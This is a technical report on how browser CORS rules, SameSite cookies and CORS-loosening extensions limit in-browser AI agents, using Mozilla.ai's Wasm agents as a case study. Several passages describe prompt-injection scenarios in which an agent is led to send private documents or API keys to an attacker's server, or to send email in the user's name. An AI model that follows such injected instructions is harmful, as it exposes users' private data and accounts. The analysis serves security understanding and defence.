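# Whether browser CORS rules and page permissions limit what an in-browser AI agent can do over the network and clipboard

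## How a browser decides what a page's code may reach

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary code carries them out. Many agents run on a server or directly on the user's computer, but an agent can also run inside a web page, as JavaScript or as WebAssembly (a binary format that lets a browser run code written in languages such as Python or Rust). Such an agent needs no installation. It fetches data and uses the clipboard through the same interfaces as a weather widget or an advertisement, and the browser applies the same rules to all of them. Browser makers designed those rules to stop one website from stealing from another, and most of them are much older than language models. How far they limit an agent depends largely on whether its code is reading data from other sites, which browsers control strictly, or sending data to them, which browsers control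 fairly loosely.

A page-hosted agent runs in a loop. The page's code sends the conversation so far to a model, which may run on a provider's server or in the browser. The model returns either text for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "fetch this address". The page's code runs the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. The model can act on the network or clipboard only through this code, which has whatever powers the browser gives the page. *WebMCP API Proposal* (Walderman, Nolan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same way of handling tool calls in a planned interface through which pages offer tools to agents. A JavaScript function in the page handles the call, and the page responds to the agent.

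An extension agent runs as a browser add-on with permissions for many sites. For example, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome can inject JavaScript into web pages (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*). An agentic browser, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, has a built-in agent that can read and act on pages from many sites.

### Origins and the same-origin policy

Browsers keep sites apart by origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a page's address. Two pages share an origin only if all three match. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* gives the example of a page from http://example.com, which cannot access the contents of a page from https://example.com because their schemes and default ports (80 and 443) differ.

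Under the same-origin policy, code from one origin may not read another origin's data. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a user who has attacker.com open in one tab and bank.com in another. The attacker's code cannot read or change the bank's page, and it cannot access the bank's cookies, the small pieces of data that keep the user logged in. Loading bank.com in a frame inside the attacker's page does not help, because the browser keeps the two frames apart as well.

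A server has to opt in before another origin's code can read its responses, because the user's browser may receive something different from what anyone could download. A program on a distant server that requests the bank's front page gets the public version. The same request from the user's browser may carry the user's cookies, or come from inside a company network that outsiders cannot reach. WHATWG's *Fetch*, the standard that defines how browsers make requests, gives both as reasons for requiring the opt-in.

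For network requests, the restriction covers reading. W3C's general rule is that one origin may send information to another but may not receive information from it. W3C acknowledges on the same page that sending is dangerous too, but says browsers cannot simply forbid it. A hyperlink is a form of sending, so under a ban each site could link only to itself.

The same-origin policy and CORS, the system by which servers relax that policy, protect other sites' data from a page-hosted agent, but they do very little against exfiltration, the sending of private data to a party that should not have it. Suppose the agent holds a private document that the user has opened in it, and then reads a web page containing a prompt injection, which is text that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. If the injected instruction is to send the document to the attacker's server, the same-origin policy does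 not prevent this, because the agent's page already has the document and only needs to send it. CORS does not prevent it either, because permission under CORS comes from the receiving server, which the attacker controls.

### The CORS protocol, step by step

Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS) is a set of HTTP headers with which a server lets code from other origins read its responses. Take a page at https://agent.example whose code calls `fetch()`, the standard JavaScript function for network requests, on an address at another origin. web.dev's *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)* breaks the basic exchange into three steps:

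1. The browser sends the request and adds an `Origin` header naming https://agent.example.
2. The server sends its response. If it is willing to share, it includes an `Access-Control-Allow-Origin` header containing either that exact origin or an asterisk, which stands for any origin.
3. The browser checks the header. If the value matches, it gives the response to the page's code.

If the header is missing or names another origin, the call fails. *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)*, in Mozilla's MDN web documentation, explains that the code can detect only that an error occurred. The details go to the browser's developer console, where a person can read them, so a model that receives only the error as its tool result has little information about what went wrong.

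The browser makes its check after the server has received the request, done whatever work the request called for and replied, so a failed check hides the reply but doesn't undo the work.

When a CORS check succeeds, the page's code can read the response body and a short list of harmless headers. The server has to name any other headers in `Access-Control-Expose-Headers` before the code can read them.

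Some requests get an earlier check. Before sending anything more elaborate than an old-fashioned web form could produce, the browser sends a preflight, a small request with the method `OPTIONS` that establishes whether the server will accept the real one. A request escapes the preflight, and developers then call it a simple request, if it meets these main conditions:

- Its method is `GET`, `HEAD` or `POST`.
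- The page's code has set no headers beyond a few safe ones, such as `Accept-Language`.
- Any `Content-Type` header, which labels the format of the body, has one of the three values that forms use: `application/x-www-form-urlencoded`, `multipart/form-data` or `text/plain`.

JSON, the text format that most modern web services exchange, has the label `application/json` and so triggers a preflight. If the page at agent.example tries to post JSON to a webmail service, this is the core of what goes out first:

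```
OPTIONS /api/send HTTP/1.1
Host: mail.example
Origin: https://agent.example
Access-Control-Request-Method: POST
Access-Control-Request-Headers: content-type
```

The browser sends the `POST` only if the server replies with a success status and with headers that permit the origin and the `Content-Type` header. The server can set how long the browser may cache this reply; the default is five seconds.

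The distinction between simple and preflighted requests is based on what pages could send before CORS. Forms could already submit data to any site before scripts could make cross-site requests, so, according to MDN, anyone running a server should already have had defences against hostile form submissions. A script that sends the same kind of request adds no new danger. A `DELETE` request or a JSON body from another site's page would have been new, and a server built without CORS in mind might have acted on it. The preflight prevents the browser from sending such requests to servers that have not allowed them.

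CORS does not cover every connection a page can open. When a page opens a WebSocket, a two-way channel that stays open, the browser follows WHATWG's standard by sending the `Origin` header but does not run a CORS check on the response. The server is responsible for checking the header and refusing connections from untrusted pages.

### Credentials, and why the asterisk stops working

By default, `fetch()` leaves cookies out of requests to other origins. The page's code can include them by setting `credentials` to `"include"`, which makes the request a credentialed request. The server must then meet stricter conditions for the page to read the response. It must name the requesting origin exactly and add a second header, `Access-Control-Allow-Credentials: true`. A trailing slash after the origin or a capital letter in `True` makes the check fail.

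The browser rejects an asterisk here even when the second header is present. An asterisk suits a response that is the same for everybody, such as a weather forecast, but a response to a request with cookies may contain one person's bank balance. A server that sends an asterisk with everything has not decided whether agent.example should see that balance. Having to name the origin should force the decision, but a careless server can copy whatever arrives in the `Origin` header into its reply, which shares private responses with every site on the web. WHATWG calls the combination of shared responses and credentials "rather unsafe" and warns of the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority (here the browser, with its cookies) uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

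### What "no-cors" mode permits

`fetch()` has a `"no-cors"` mode that sends a request without requiring CORS headers in return, but the page's code can't read the response. The browser receives the server's real response and gives the code an opaque one, with a status of 0, no headers and no body. The mode therefore doesn't provide the way around CORS errors that developers often hope for. It exists because browsers have always let pages display images and run scripts from other sites without letting them inspect the raw data.

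The mode also limits requests to the methods and headers that need no preflight. A `POST` in this mode can still carry a long text to any server that accepts it. If an agent is following injected instructions, the attacker can read that text on the receiving server even though the agent can't read the reply.

### When cookies go along: the SameSite rules

A browser may leave cookies out of a request even when the page's code asks to include them. The site that sets a cookie can give it a `SameSite` attribute, which the browser checks when a request goes from one site to another. The term "site" is broader than "origin". Two addresses belong to the same site if they share a scheme and a registrable domain (such as example.com), even if their subdomains and ports differ, as web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"* explains. An agent at assistant.company.com and a personnel system at hr.company.com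 therefore have different origins but belong to the same site. `SameSite` will not keep the personnel system's cookies out of the agent's requests, though the agent still cannot read the responses without permission under CORS.

*Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025) sets the rules for when a browser sends cookies with requests between different sites. A cookie marked `Strict` is not sent. A cookie marked `Lax` is sent only when the request navigates the whole tab and uses a method, such as `GET`, that should not change anything, as when a user clicks a link. A cookie marked `None` may be sent with any request. The IESG approved this specification as a Proposed Standard on 2 December 2025 (*Protocol Action*, 2025), but browsers still differ in how they treat a cookie with no `SameSite` attribute. Chrome has treated such cookies as `Lax` since version 80 and Edge since version 86, according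 to web.dev's *SameSite cookies explained*, while Safari does not support that default. Firefox tried the default but dropped it because too many websites broke, according to a later reply in *Enable sameSite=lax by default*, a Mozilla bug thread opened by baku. The reply adds that Firefox treats unmarked cookies as `None` and that Mozilla had no plans to try again in 2025.

In addition to `SameSite`, browsers have their own policies on third-party cookies, which belong to a site other than the one in the address bar. Safari blocks these cookies. Firefox by default stores them separately for each site the user visits, according to Smashing Magazine's *Reliably Detecting Third-Party Cookie Blocking In 2025* (2025), so a cookie from a direct visit to mail.example is not available to requests that start from agent.example. Chrome still allows third-party cookies by default. Google long planned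 to phase them out but kept the existing settings in April 2025, according to the analytics company Plausible.

Together, the rules give the following results when a user logs in to mail.example and then opens agent.example, with each browser at its default settings.

| `SameSite` value of the login cookie | Does it go with a background `fetch()` that asks for cookies? | Does it go with a form `POST` that navigates the whole tab? |
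|---|---|---|
| `Strict` | No | No |
| `Lax` | No | No |
| None set | No | Yes in Firefox and Safari; in Chrome and Edge only if the cookie is very new |
| `None` | Yes in Chrome and Edge; no in Firefox and Safari | Yes |

The right-hand column is more permissive because a request that navigates the tab makes mail.example the site in the address bar, so its cookies are no longer third-party. The exception for new cookies supports logins that end with a `POST` from another site.

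### Four requests from one page

The user at agent.example has given the page-hosted agent a task, and the model proposes four tool calls while working on it. Readers can build similar requests in Willison's *CORS Fetch Tester* (2025), a web page that shows which headers and body content a script can read.

Suppose an agent fetches exchange rates from an open API with a plain `GET`. The browser sends the URL, including anything the agent has put in the query string, along with the `Origin` header and the usual technical headers. It sends no cookies, because the code did not ask for them. The API returns an asterisk in `Access-Control-Allow-Origin`, so the agent can read the rates. If the code had set `credentials` to `"include"`, the asterisk would not have been enough and the call would have failed. It would also have failed if the API's operator had not added the header, even though the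 rates are public and the user could read them by opening the address in a new tab.

(b) The agent's code next sends a `GET` to the inbox at mail.example and asks the browser to include cookies. This is a simple request, so the browser sends it without a preflight. In Chrome or Edge, the browser includes the login cookie if the mail service marked it `None`, and the server returns the user's real inbox page. In the other cases in the table, the server does not recognize the user and presumably returns a login page. The browser withholds the response either way because the mail service has not named https://agent.example in its headers. The code gets an error, so the agent cannot tell which page the server returned. In `"no-cors"` mode, the code would get an equally uninformative opaque response.

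(c) The agent tries to send an email by posting two form fields, a recipient and a message, to mail.example. A form-style `POST` needs no preflight either, so the browser sends the whole message immediately. If the request includes the login cookie and the server has no further defences, the server sends the email in the user's name. The agent gets the same bare error as before. It might well take this for a failure and try again, which would send the email twice.

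Cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an attack that uses such requests, long predates AI agents. Valsorda (2025), in *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, explains that CORS governs whether responses are shared, while CSRF depends on a server accepting requests that change something, whether or not the attacker sees the reply. His example is a hidden form that transfers money. A page-hosted agent could also submit a real form instead of calling `fetch()`, and the right-hand column of the table would then apply. If it submitted the form in its own tab, the agent's page would disappear from that tab. Valsorda judges that the move to `Lax` by default has "mostly failed" because it broke too many logins, and that the compromises browsers adopted, including a two-minute exemption for new cookies, are not an effective defence.

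He recommends a server-side defence. Since 2023, major browsers have attached a `Sec-Fetch-Site` header to requests for secure addresses. It shows whether a request came from the same origin, the same site or elsewhere, and a server can refuse any state-changing request that came from elsewhere. The older method is to put a secret token in each form, which the server checks when the form is submitted. This works only because the same-origin policy prevents a page from another origin from reading the form and copying the token, so a restriction on reading indirectly limits what a page can accomplish by sending.

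(d) Finally, the agent tries the mail service's JSON interface. The content type `application/json` triggers the preflight, which never carries cookies. The mail server's reply does not permit agent.example, so the browser doesn't send the message and the server sends no email. This is the only one of the four calls in which CORS prevents an action as well as hiding a result. However, the preflight goes to the full address of the intended request, so if the agent had written private data into that address, the server would have received it before refusing.

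The protection also depends on the server checking the request's `Content-Type`. The agent's code could label the same JSON text as `text/plain`, and the browser would then treat the request as simple and send it without a preflight. A server that parses any body as JSON without checking the label would act on it. WHATWG addresses this kind of mistake when it discusses fetching a "naïve" endpoint and explains why browsers parse the `Content-Type` header so strictly. If the server approves a preflight, the browser sends the real `POST`, with cookies subject to the same `SameSite` rules. The agent can read the response only if it has CORS headers of its own.

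### Controls outside CORS

A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a list, set by a page's author, of the places the page may load content from and connect to. The browser checks this list before sending a request, so unlike CORS, a CSP can stop the agent's page from sending data if the policy is strict enough.

A page can use features such as the camera or the user's location only if the user agrees to the browser's permission prompt. Some interfaces also require user activation, the browser's record of a recent real click or key press in the page. A call that an agent makes on its own a few minutes after the last click can fail for that reason alone.

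## Mozilla.ai's Wasm agents and the CORS errors they meet

In 2025 Mozilla.ai, an AI company founded by the maker of Firefox, published a small set of agents, each a single HTML file. The agent runs when the user opens the file in a browser, with nothing else to install. In its announcement, *Wasm-agents*, Mozilla.ai calls this environment "sandboxed by construction", but it also tells users to switch off a browser protection if they want an agent to retrieve web pages.

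The code is in the public GitHub repository mozilla-ai/wasm-agents-blueprint, which Mozilla.ai has not archived. Mozilla.ai describes the project as experimental and has published no releases. The project page, *WASM Agents*, is dated 2 July 2025. Mozilla.ai added a web-search tool to the code after the announcement.

### What the file contains

Mozilla.ai wrote the agents in Python, which browsers cannot run directly. Each file therefore loads Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, and uses it to run three pieces of code. The first installs Python packages. The second turns off the agent library's activity traces, which break in Pyodide because they use threads. The third is the agent.

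The agent library is OpenAI's Agents SDK, which runs the loop of model calls and tool calls. The model runs outside the page and is reached through an endpoint, a web address that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. The default is OpenAI's endpoint and its model gpt-4o, but the user can substitute another server, including one on the same computer, such as Ollama. To use OpenAI's models, the user pastes an API key (a secret string that identifies the paying account) into `config.js`, a short script that the page loads.

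The demo `tool_calling.html` has two tools. `count_character_occurrences` counts how often a character appears in a word and needs no network access. It helps with the question of how many Rs are in "strawberry", which language models are known to get wrong. `visit_webpage` downloads the page at a given address, converts it to plain formatted text and returns that text to the model.

The tool accepts any address the model supplies. One sample prompt in *Tool-Calling Agent With Local LLM*, the demo for models that run on the user's own computer, allows the model to follow links "as long as they point to the same domain", but no code enforces that limit.

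### One failed page visit

Another sample prompt asks how many stars the project any-agent has on GitHub. In a browser with its normal settings, the attempt goes as follows:

1. The page's code sends the question to the model with descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model returns a tool call naming `visit_webpage` and the address of the project's GitHub page.
3. The tool calls `requests.get`, a standard Python function for downloading a page. Python in a browser cannot open network connections of its own, so the underlying library passes the request to `fetch()` or to the older `XMLHttpRequest`, as urllib3's *Pyodide, Emscripten, and PyScript* explains.
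4. The browser sends the request to GitHub. It is a plain `GET` and the tool adds no headers, so there is no preflight.
5. GitHub returns the page without a CORS header that permits the agent's origin. The browser withholds the content from the Python code and writes the reason to the developer console.
6. `requests.get` fails. The tool catches the failure and gives the model a line of text that reports an error fetching the page.
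7. The model tells the user that it could not reach the page.

The project's README, *Wasm Agents Blueprint*, has a screenshot of such an answer, which begins "I am unable to access the GitHub page for...", with the CORS error visible in the console below it. Writing the agent in Python does not exempt it from the browser's network restrictions. Pydantic's *Emscripten Support*, the documentation for a different Python library, notes that the browser handles all connections and restricts them as it does requests from JavaScript.

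In a second screenshot, the agent wrongly reports "an issue connecting to the website". The connection worked and the site responded, but the model cannot detect this because a CORS failure produces much the same error as a site that is down. The agent may well try other addresses, since the demo allows up to 20 turns. Each attempt sends a real request, including any private data that injected instructions have led the model to put in the address.

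### The origin of a local file

The address of a file opened from disk starts with `file://` and has no host or port from which to form a normal origin. Under the web's URL standard, browser makers decide how to handle this case, but when in doubt they should use a new opaque origin, which matches no other. According to a WebKit bug report, Firefox gives the origin of a file address as `null`, whereas WebKit, the engine in Safari, gave `file://`.

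For network requests, MDN's *Access-Control-Allow-Origin header* explains that the origin of a `file:` page becomes the word `null`. The request in step 4 therefore includes these lines:

```
GET /mozilla-ai/any-agent HTTP/1.1
Host: github.com
Origin: null
```

GitHub could make the response readable by sending `Access-Control-Allow-Origin` with either an asterisk or `null`. MDN advises against `null`, because any website can create a document with that origin, for example in a sandboxed frame. A server that allows `null` for one local agent therefore also allows hostile pages. It cannot use the origin to distinguish the agent's file from other local files, because their requests all carry `null`.

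The asterisk in `Access-Control-Allow-Origin: *` does not work for requests with cookies. In an unmodified browser, an agent opened from disk can therefore read only what a carefully configured server shares with the whole web. Putting the file on a web server would give it an origin that other servers could list as allowed, but GitHub would still have no particular reason to list it.

### The project's remedy

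Mozilla.ai's README lists a workaround for the CORS errors in each browser. Firefox users can install the extension CORS Everywhere, and Chrome users can install Cross Domain - CORS. Both extensions make cross-origin responses readable even when the server has not permitted it. Safari users can instead select "Disable cross-origin restrictions" in the browser's developer settings.

The announcement describes this as disabling CORS and reminds users to enable it again afterwards. (Strictly, the user switches off the same-origin policy's restriction on reading.) The README has no such reminder, though a user with an error message is more likely to look there, and the agent's code does not check whether the protection is back on.

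After the change, the agent still cannot open the user's files or start programs, because those limits do not depend on CORS. But the user has given up the protection that kept one site's code from reading another site's data, which is a lot to lose for a publicly available star count.

Such a large concession is necessary because the browser does not distinguish public pages from private ones. It withholds both unless the server opts in, and most operators of ordinary websites have never had a reason to do so. AI Focus' *dangerous*, an essay on the web's security model, gives the example of RSS feeds, which sites publish so that other programs can read their latest articles. A feed reader that runs entirely in a web page cannot fetch most feeds, because hardly any sites add a CORS header to them.

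A web-reading agent has the same problem on a larger scale. CORS contains the agent well but also blocks most of what the user wanted it to do, so the user has a good reason to disable it. Mozilla.ai gives no figures on how many users followed its advice or later restored the protection. The advice does show that a developer with no hostile purpose, at a company closely tied to a browser maker, found the restriction too tight for a basic demo.

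### Why the page can reach a model

The model endpoint is also at another origin, so the agent's calls to it must pass the same checks as its page visits. Each call is a `POST` with a JSON body and the API key in a header, and either the JSON body or the key header alone triggers a preflight. The agent can use the model only because the provider's server allows requests from web pages.

Model providers can allow cross-origin requests more safely than a webmail service could. Browsers attach cookies automatically, which lets a hostile page use a login that it cannot see. A model API identifies the customer by a key that the page's code has to supply, so a hostile page without the key gets nothing useful. The main danger is that developers will leave keys where other people can find them.

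Willison (2024) writes in *Claude’s API now supports CORS requests, enabling client-side applications* that Anthropic had resisted browser access for that reason. In August 2024 he discovered that Anthropic's API had begun to accept requests from web pages if they included the header `anthropic-dangerous-direct-browser-access: true`. His page that turns webcam photos into haiku no longer needed a server of his own to relay its requests.

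As a separate safeguard, Anthropic's JavaScript library does not run in a browser unless the developer sets `dangerouslyAllowBrowser` to true. Anthropic's *TypeScript SDK* explains that running the library in a browser can expose secret credentials. OpenAI's JavaScript library has an option with the same name and purpose (*chore(docs): update browser support information*, 2024). These options are warnings to developers, and a server can still refuse requests after a developer sets one. Hau reports in *Authentication error when fetching API from claude in Chef Claude project* that Anthropic's server refused a request sent with the option set, because of the settings of the organization that owned the account.

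Developers disagree about which providers accept requests from web pages. Fran Bar Instance, who describes a page-hosted agent library called ClientAgentJS in *AI Without Backend*, writes that Anthropic and Google accept them but OpenAI does not. Kowalczyk, in *Calling Grok, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, OpenRouter API from the browser*, reports that OpenAI works but Google and Anthropic are blocked. Kowalczyk's claim about Anthropic conflicts with the opt-in header that Willison found, and may simply predate it. Kowalczyk is probably right about OpenAI, since most of Mozilla.ai's demos call OpenAI directly from the page by default.

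### Holding a key in page code

The key in `config.js` is plain text. Few people can see it while the file stays on the user's disk. If the user uploads the folder to a public website, every visitor's browser downloads the key with the page, so any visitor can copy it and spend money on the owner's account. Willison considers browser access reasonable for internal tools with trusted users, and for pages that ask each visitor to supply a key. His haiku page asks for the visitor's key and stores it in the browser.

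Any code in the page can read the key. In Mozilla.ai's files, this includes Pyodide, which the page loads from a public content network, and the Python packages it installs at startup. The model does not receive the key, because the page sends it in a request header rather than in the conversation. Neither of the demo's two original tools can retrieve it.

An agent that can run code written by the model would be less secure. Python in Pyodide can access the page's JavaScript objects, and `config.js` stores the key in one of them. Injected instructions could make the agent read the key and send it to an attacker's server, and CORS would not stop the agent from sending it.

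A thief can still steal a temporary key but has only a short time to use it, which limits the damage. According to AI Focus, OpenAI recommends such keys for pages that connect to its real-time audio service. But the page needs a server to issue them, and the appeal of a single-file agent is that it doesn't need one.

In *3W for In-Browser AI*, a guest post on Mozilla.ai's blog, Baris runs the model inside the browser, which removes the need for an API key and an endpoint. This takes up memory, and a model with eight billion parameters took two to three minutes to download and start. The first version only generated text, but the project's repository, *wasm browser agents blueprint*, now lists a demo with tools for visiting pages and searching the web. Running the model in the page does not change what the page may read, so the agent's requests to other sites still need those sites' permission.

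### Tools that run outside the browser

CORS applies only to requests that a browser makes. Many model providers now offer tools that run on their servers, so the browser never contacts the sites those tools access.

With Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, for example, the page sends its usual request to Anthropic with the tool enabled, the model chooses an address, and Anthropic's servers retrieve the text. An agent using this tool could try to fetch the GitHub page in the earlier example, and the missing CORS header wouldn't block it. The tool has other limits, such as not supporting sites that need JavaScript to display their content.

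Anthropic's servers receive only the public version of a page, which is enough to answer the question about GitHub stars. For public pages, a server-side tool therefore does much of what a CORS-loosening extension does for Mozilla.ai's users, without letting page code read their private data on other sites.

The tool can still send private data out. Anthropic warns of this risk when a model handles sensitive data alongside untrusted content, and limits the tool to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in the user's messages, the results of tools that the page ran, or earlier searches and fetches. Willison (2025) considers the ban on addresses the model makes up the most protective of these rules, because a typical attack tells the model to encode private data in a new address on the attacker's server.

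Despite the ban, an attacker could still extract a little information with each fetch by filling a web page with prepared links and instructing the model to choose between them based on what a private document contains. Anthropic acknowledges some remaining risk and lets developers restrict the tool to a list of domains, which Willison considers a much stronger safeguard than the ban. The list prevents this leak as long as the attacker cannot see the traffic to any domain on it.

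OpenAI also offers tools that run on its own servers, including web search, according to *ツール* ("Tools"), the Japanese documentation for the SDK that the Wasm agents use. *Web search* describes a newer OpenAI interface in which developers can limit searches to up to 100 domains or choose a cached mode that uses only saved copies of pages. A cached search sends nothing to the live site, so an attacker who runs that site learns nothing from the search.

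Mozilla.ai itself later added `search_tavily`, which follows the same pattern with a third company. The page uses another key from `config.js` to send a query to the search service Tavily, which returns titles, addresses and text from sites across the web. Only Tavily's server, not the sites in the results, has to permit the page's request.

A developer can also set up a proxy, a server that fetches pages for the agent and returns them with the CORS headers the browser requires. MDN's *CORS errors* recommends this when the developer has no control over the remote server. The proxy's operator can see every address the agent requests and every response, which is a reason to be wary of the free public proxies some developers use for testing. A private proxy needs care too. Strangers can use it if it accepts requests from anyone, and a proxy inside a company network can fetch internal pages and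 make them readable to the agent.

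## Browser extensions that loosen CORS

Users can give a browser extension powers that no ordinary page has. Some extensions use those powers to let pages read cross-origin responses that the server has not agreed to share. Their developers mostly offer them for testing websites, but Mozilla.ai also recommends them so that its Wasm agents can read the web.

The popular extensions rewrite a response's headers before the browser checks them. Others fetch the data in their own background code and pass it to the page. In Chrome, background code can send login cookies that the browser would leave out of the page's own request, so an agent may be able to read much more with the second kind of extension.

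### Rewriting response headers

Mozilla.ai suggests the CORS Everywhere extension to Firefox users. Its developer, spenibus, writes in *CORS Everywhere* that it doesn't disable any security in Firefox and only alters HTTP traffic to "make the browser believe the server has answered favorably". When an agent requests a GitHub page, the extension adds the CORS header that GitHub left out. Firefox still runs its check, but the check now succeeds without GitHub's permission.

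How much private data this exposes depends on which headers the extension adds. Allow CORS had 800,000 Chrome users in June 2026. Its developer, Muyor, in *Allow CORS*, explains that it adds an asterisk:

```
Access-Control-Allow-Origin: *
```

If an extension sets the `Access-Control-Allow-Origin` header to an asterisk, the browser still stops a page from reading responses to requests made with cookies. The page can read only responses to requests made without them, which for most websites contain only what any stranger could download. Agarwal (2022), in *Helping or Hindering?*, a study of extensions that change security headers, describes CORS as failing securely in this case. Agarwal makes an exception for devices on the user's own network, such as routers, because they may share information with anyone who can connect to them, and a hostile page can connect through the user's browser.

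Other extensions copy the requesting page's origin into the response and add permission for cookies:

```
Access-Control-Allow-Origin: https://agent.example
Access-Control-Allow-Credentials: true
```

The browser accepts these headers for a credentialed request, so if the request carries the user's login cookie, the page can read the user's private version of the response. A server that echoes every `Origin` header it receives creates the same risk, but only for its own users' data, whereas the extension creates it for responses from every server.

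One reason to choose the riskier headers is that asterisks break websites. In *The ability for extension to tamper with Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS) headers*, a post on Opera's forum, the researcher doliere found that an extension called CORS Toggle stopped YouTube videos from playing. YouTube's servers had presumably named an exact origin so that the player could send cookies, and the extension replaced that origin with an asterisk. The Chrome Web Store's *Anti-CORS, anti-CSP* listing advertises its use of an exact origin as an advantage over other extensions and says YouTube and Google Docs will keep working, but this approach exposes more of the user's data than an asterisk does.

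Two unrelated extensions are called CORS Unblock. The one by balvin.perrie, which has 200,000 users, alters every response the browser receives, according to the Chrome Web Store's *CORS Unblock* listing. Its summary mentions an asterisk, the wildcard for any origin, but its default settings use the requesting origin instead and allow cookies.

The other CORS Unblock has a permission system. Its developer, rxliuli, writes in *CORS Unblock* that a web app asks to reach a particular domain, the extension shows the user the names of the site and the domain, and the user accepts or rejects the pair. The extension rewrites response headers rather than relaying requests, and the approvals determine which responses it rewrites.

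### Relaying requests through the extension

FranzAI Bridge is a Chrome extension for pages that call AI services without a server of their own. It handles a request in four steps:

1. Before the page's own scripts run, the extension replaces the page's `fetch()` with its own function.
2. When the page's code requests an address at another origin, this function passes the request to the extension's background script.
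3. The background script checks the page and the destination against its lists of what the user allows, and adds an API key if the user has stored one for that destination.
4. It makes the request and returns the response to the page.

Chrome for Developers' *Cross-origin network requests* explains that an extension's background script can read data from a site without the server's consent if the extension has a host permission, which is the right to act on a given set of sites. An extension can request a single host or, with the pattern `https://*/`, every HTTPS site. Chrome ignores any path after the host, so an extension can't request access to only the public section of a site.

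Unlike Mozilla.ai's agents, the relay keeps the API key hidden from the page's code. An attacker who gained control of the page could not copy the key, but could still spend the owner's money by making requests through the bridge. Any website may be able to do the same, because FranzAI Bridge lets a page switch the relay on for itself by including a certain `<meta>` tag in its HTML, even if the user has not switched it on for that domain. The documentation also lists a check on the page's origin, but qualifies it with "if enforced".

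Relays pass requests to background code partly because Chrome no longer gives the same access to content scripts, the parts of an extension that run inside web pages. Before 2019, a content script could fetch data from any site its extension had host permission for. The Chromium Projects' *Changes to Cross-Origin Requests in Chrome Extension Content Scripts* explains how this weakened Site Isolation, which runs different sites in separate processes and keeps each site's data out of the others' processes. A content script shares a process with the page it works on, so Chrome had to let that process receive data from all the extension's permitted sites. An attacker who exploited a bug in the process could then pose as the content script and request the same data.

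Chrome stopped exempting content scripts' cross-origin requests from CORS in stages. Chrome 73 began to block such requests in 2019, with exceptions for extensions that relied on them. Chrome 85 made content scripts follow the page's CORS rules in 2020, and Chrome 87 removed the exceptions. A request from a content script now carries the page's origin, and the server has to permit that origin. According to zombie's *Deprecate Cross-Origin requests from content scripts in Manifest v3*, Firefox 101 applied the same rule to extensions built to Manifest V3, the newer extension standard, but left older extensions as they were.

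In the Firefox discussion, developers objected that background code may use the wrong login. Firefox users can keep separate accounts in separate container tabs, and a background request does not automatically use the cookies of the tab that prompted it. An agent in a work account's tab could therefore receive a page from the user's personal account.

Moving requests to the background does not help if the background code fetches any address it receives. The Chromium Projects compares such an extension to an open proxy and warns that a malicious website may be able to forge messages to the background code and read other sites. In its safer example, the content script sends only a product number, and the background code builds the price-lookup address from it. A general tool like Mozilla.ai's `visit_webpage` cannot follow this advice because its purpose is to fetch any address the model chooses.

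### Seven extensions compared

All the extensions in the table except FranzAI Bridge rewrite headers. Koc's *Safe CORS* describes the most unusual one, which has no button and which a page's own script switches on for the current tab. A dash means the developer does not mention the feature or the store shows no number.

| Extension | Users in 2026 | Pages that gain access | Removes CSP? | Allows cookies? | Who switches it on? | Does the user approve each site the page reads? |
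|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow CORS | 800,000 (June) | All | – | No, adds an asterisk | User | No |
| CORS Unblock (balvin.perrie) | 200,000 (August) | All | Optional | Yes, by default | User | No |
| CORS Everywhere | 23,211 (May) | All, or those on a list | – | Yes, judging by its FAQ | User | No |
| Anti-CORS, anti-CSP | 5,000 (July) | Pages on hostnames the user selects | Yes, after a reload | Yes | User | No |
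| CORS Unblock (rxliuli) | 309 (May; 236 on Chrome, 73 on Firefox) | Those the user approves | – | – | User, at the page's request | Yes |
| Safe CORS | 6 (May) | Those in a tab where a page has switched it on | – | – | Page script | No |
| FranzAI Bridge | – | Those on enabled domains | No, but relayed requests avoid it | – | User, or a tag in the page | Through a list of destinations |

Extensions with finer controls have far fewer users. The one that requires approval for each pair of sites has about 300, while the two at the top of the table, which loosen CORS on every page at once, together have about a million. Some of these users may rarely turn the extension on, since both are inactive until the user presses a button.

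Koc calls Safe CORS safe because it affects only one tab and resets when that tab closes. This design prevents users from accidentally leaving CORS protection off everywhere. But the page turns the extension on by dispatching an event, so a hostile page that knew the event's name could turn it on too. The extension has six users, so few attackers would target it.

### The four requests again

In the earlier example, a page at agent.example made four requests, one to an exchange-rate API and three to a mail service where the user had logged in. The next table shows the results in Chrome with its default cookie settings. It assumes that the page and the relay both set their mail requests to include cookies, and that the relay has a host permission for mail.example.

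| Request | Extension adds an asterisk | Extension names the origin and allows cookies | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Read exchange rates | Agent reads them, even if the API sends no CORS header | Same | Same |
| (b) Read the inbox | Agent gets an error | Agent reads the inbox if the login cookie is marked `None`, and otherwise what a logged-out visitor would get | Agent reads the inbox, whatever the cookie's `SameSite` value |
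| (c) Send an email as a form | Server may send it; agent gets an error | Server may send it; agent reads the reply | Server may send it, even if the cookie is `Strict`; agent reads the reply |
| (d) Send an email as JSON | Browser blocks the message | Browser sends the message, with the cookie if it is marked `None` | Extension sends the message with the cookie |

The relay gets the inbox because Chrome treats an extension's request as same-site if the extension has a host permission for the destination, so the request can carry even `Strict` cookies (Chrome for Developers, *Storage and cookies*). This exemption does not apply if the user blocks third-party cookies. Chrome may also leave out partitioned cookies, which a site sets separately for each site that embeds it. Adomas (2025) reports in *Service Worker fetch does not include cookies with partition keys* that this broke the browser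 extension of Zotero, a reference manager, on some websites behind Cloudflare.

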